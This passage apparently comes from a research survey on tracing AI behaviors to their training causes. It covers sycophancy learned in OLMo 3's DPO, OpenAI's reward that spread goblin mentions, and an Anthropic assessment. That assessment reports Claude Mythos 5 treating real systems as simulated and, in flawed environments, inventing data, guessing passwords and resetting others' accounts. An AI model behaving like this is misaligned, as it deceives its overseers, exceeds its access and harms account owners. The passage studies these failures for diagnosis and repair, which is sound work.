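Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with an activation probe based on Xiao and Aranguri's. Removing up to 60,000 top-ranked pairs had little effect on the rate, and they concluded that the cause was spread across the dataset. Their probe, however, differs from the version that Xiao and Aranguri found to work best. To build the direction v, they ran the new, sycophantic responses through M₁, the model from after DPO, instead of M₀. If r₁ is a new response and r₀ an old one, that direction is the sum of two parts:

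$$\big[\bar a(p,r_1;M_0)-\bar a(p,r_0;M_0)\big] + \big[\bar a(p,r_1;M_1)-\bar a(p,r_1;M_0)\big]$$

The first part is Xiao and Aranguri's direction. The second measures how DPO changed the model's activations on identical text, which could reflect anything DPO taught, including a preference for bold headings. Xiao and Aranguri compared the two versions on OLMo 2 and found similar directions, with cosines of 0.89 to 0.96. But adding their preferred version to the model's activations produced harmful answers 29% of the time, versus 19% for the other. The probe that failed on OLMo 3 may therefore have been weaker than it needed to be.

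### Evidence that does not depend on the probe

Even a perfect ranking would probably have failed this test. Blank and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs.

| Delta-learning pairs used in training | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All (about 125,000) | 38.1% |

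The full DPO dataset gives 31.6%, so 75,000 random pairs are enough to reproduce the effect. If a method's top 60,000 had all been delta-learning pairs, removing them would still have left about 65,000, and the table suggests that those alone would produce a rate near 30%. The failed removal therefore doesn't show whether the ranking was good or bad.

The random subsets do not prove that every pair contributes, either. If one pair in 50 caused the whole behavior, a random 75,000 would still contain about 1,500 such pairs. A better test is to train on only the most suspicious pairs and see whether this produces more of the behavior than training on the same number of random ones. Blank and colleagues did this with another method, logit-linear selection. It gives the model a system prompt telling it to yield to social pressure, then scores each pair by how much the prompt raises the probability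 of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Training on the top 25,000 pairs produced at most 3 points more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the top pairs produced no more sycophancy than the random pairs did.

The same method found an influential subset in an older preference dataset, so it can work when such a subset exists. But it scored only the first 20 tokens of each response and would miss any later signal. The evidence for a diffuse cause is therefore good but not conclusive. It is mainly that neither this method nor the language-model judge found a concentrated one.

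Training on the two halves of the dataset separately did locate most of the effect. The delta-learning half alone produced 38.1% sycophancy and the half that GPT-4.1 judged produced 21.1%. The second figure is also what remains when the delta-learning half is absent, so leaving that half out removes 10.5 of the 19.1 points that DPO added. Leaving out the judged half raises the rate by 6.5 points instead, although training on it alone increases sycophancy by 8.6. Whether that half looks harmful or protective depends on whether the tester trains on it alone or removes it from the mixture. (Both runs also omitted the multi-turn conversations, and both trained on less than half of the data.)

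Reversing the labels gave a more striking result. When Blank and colleagues kept the same delta-learning prompts and responses but made the small model's answers the accepted ones, sycophancy fell to 0.6%. DPO behaves as if it were maximizing a reward, and if one model C wrote every accepted response and another model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for a response y is:

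$$\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

Here p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models assign to the response. The student can learn any habit that distinguishes the two teachers, even if no single pair shows it. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

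Larger teachers are often more sycophantic, so size might explain this relationship. The two OLMo 2 teachers are an exception, since the 7B model gives in more often than the 32B (46% against 27%). The student's rate was 17.9% with the 7B model as the accepted teacher and 11.9% with the roles reversed. The difference is small and comes from one run each, but it follows the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size.

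None of these experiments uses the activation probe, so they would still point to the choice of teachers as the cause even if the probe were badly built. They also suggest a remedy, which is to take accepted and rejected responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward used in reinforcement learning. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed that these words were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses. But its instructions asked for playful language, so the concentration did not show that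 training was responsible.

To find out, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from training that contained either word with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give the creature outputs higher scores in 76.2% of the audited datasets. One way to write such a comparison, for a dataset with T tasks, is:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\bar r_t^{\text{ with word}} - \bar r_t^{\text{ without}}\Big)$$

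The two terms are the average rewards on task t for outputs with and without the word. Comparing within a task prevents the common mistake of attributing reward differences between tasks to the word. For example, requests for fantasy stories might produce many goblins and also tend to score highly, even if the reward doesn't depend on goblins. This comparison is also close to what GRPO acts on, and it needs only saved outputs and rewards, with no gradients or retraining.

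The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward gave the words higher scores, not the size of the advantage. A reward unrelated to the words would do this in about half of the datasets by chance, and OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the average difference in score. It also reports no leave-out retraining. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality in March, but only because users could no longer select it, not because the model had changed.

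OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The company attributes this to transfer. That is plausible, but another cause that affected both conditions could produce the same pattern. Retraining without the reward would distinguish the two explanations.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used these words even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The company describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's outputs become fine-tuning data, and those data strengthen the habit. The search also turned up mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

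GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, the company told Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. Because it made both changes, a later decline in creature mentions would not show how much each had contributed.

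### A search that found no single environment

Anthropic tried to trace a more serious behavior in a September 2026 assessment. The assessment covered four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept concluding that everything it saw was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and looked for its origin in the model's reinforcement learning.

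Language-model classifiers flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. A narrower pattern, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because it thought the environment was simulated, appeared in about 0.025% of episodes. Most of these were in a group of computer-use tasks that flaws in the environments had made impossible to complete as intended. The model responded by inventing data, guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. Many of those environments have since been repaired or removed.

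This comes close to identifying responsible environments, but Anthropic did not conclude that those environments caused the incident. The company found no single root cause, and the behavior became less common during training, which suggests that the rewards did not generally encourage it. A falling rate is indirect evidence, because a few environments could reward a behavior while many others suppress it. Comparing rewards within the same task, as OpenAI did, would test those few environments directly.

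The best-supported contributor was a lack of training environments that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. Anthropic had built early versions of these environments and trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. It released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. After the incidents, it resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of the original run, using a broader set of these environments. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the checkpoint both came from.

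That experiment supports adding such environments, but it doesn't measure the effect of the original omission, because the new set was larger and more varied than the one Anthropic had left out. It also shows a limit of ranking, since a method that scores the environments in a run can't identify a missing one.

### Why planted tests miss these causes

The cause of OLMo 3's sycophancy, unlike the bonus that Nautiyal planted, appears to be spread over as many as 125,000 pairs. A test with one or a few plants can't show how well a method handles a cause this spread out. Removing the top-ranked data is also the wrong check for such a cause, as the 60,000 removed pairs showed. Training on the top-ranked data alone, as in the experiment with logit-linear selection, is more informative.

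When a behavior spreads to other environments, the one that caused it becomes harder to identify. Once mentions of goblins had spread beyond the Nerdy instructions, they could appear in rollouts from environments whose rewards had nothing to do with them, and a text search or similarity ranking might flag all of those environments. A planted test usually measures the behavior in the setting where the reward applies, or on similar tasks, so it reveals little about whether a method can distinguish the environment where a behavior started from those where it later appeared.

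Reusing model outputs puts the original cause outside the run that the developer examines. An attribution method applied only to GPT-5.5's own environments could not have found a reward used on an earlier model. A method that also covered the fine-tuning data could, at best, have found the examples that carried the habit over. To reproduce this in a planted test, the tester could train one model with a planted environment, fine-tune a second model on some of the first model's outputs, and leave that environment out of the second model's reinforcement learning. The correct answer would then include both the inherited examples and the environment behind them. Finding the environment would require records of which model wrote each example and how that model was trained, much as Xiao and Aranguri needed a record of which model wrote each response.

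A tester can also deliberately leave out a protective environment, training one model with it and another without it. In the first run, the method would have to give that environment a strongly negative score, meaning that the environment reduces the unwanted behavior. Recall at a budget ignores negative scores, so the tester would have to grade the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. In the second run, the only useful answer is that no environment present explains the behavior.

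All of these methods except clustering begin with a behavior that someone has already noticed. Users complained about ChatGPT's tone before anyone counted its mentions of goblins, and Anthropic says it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analyzed the incidents. Xiao and Aranguri used clustering to find harmful compliance without looking for it. They took a sample of real user prompts, measured how the model's response to each had changed during DPO, and compared those changes with the directions of a sample of training pairs. Grouping similar prompts and pairs revealed several new habits, including bold headings, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. People still had to read the groups and decide which ones mattered.

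The method can only reveal changes that the sampled prompts bring out. When Xiao and Aranguri applied it to a 7B model from the OLMo 3 family, the groups they reported included harmful role-play, which rose from 39% to 70% on the relevant prompts. Sycophancy was not among the groups. The sample may have included few prompts in which a user disputed a correct answer. A planted test of discovery would give the tracing team the training records and the models from before and after training, but no description of a symptom. The team would have to find the planted behavior before looking for its cause.
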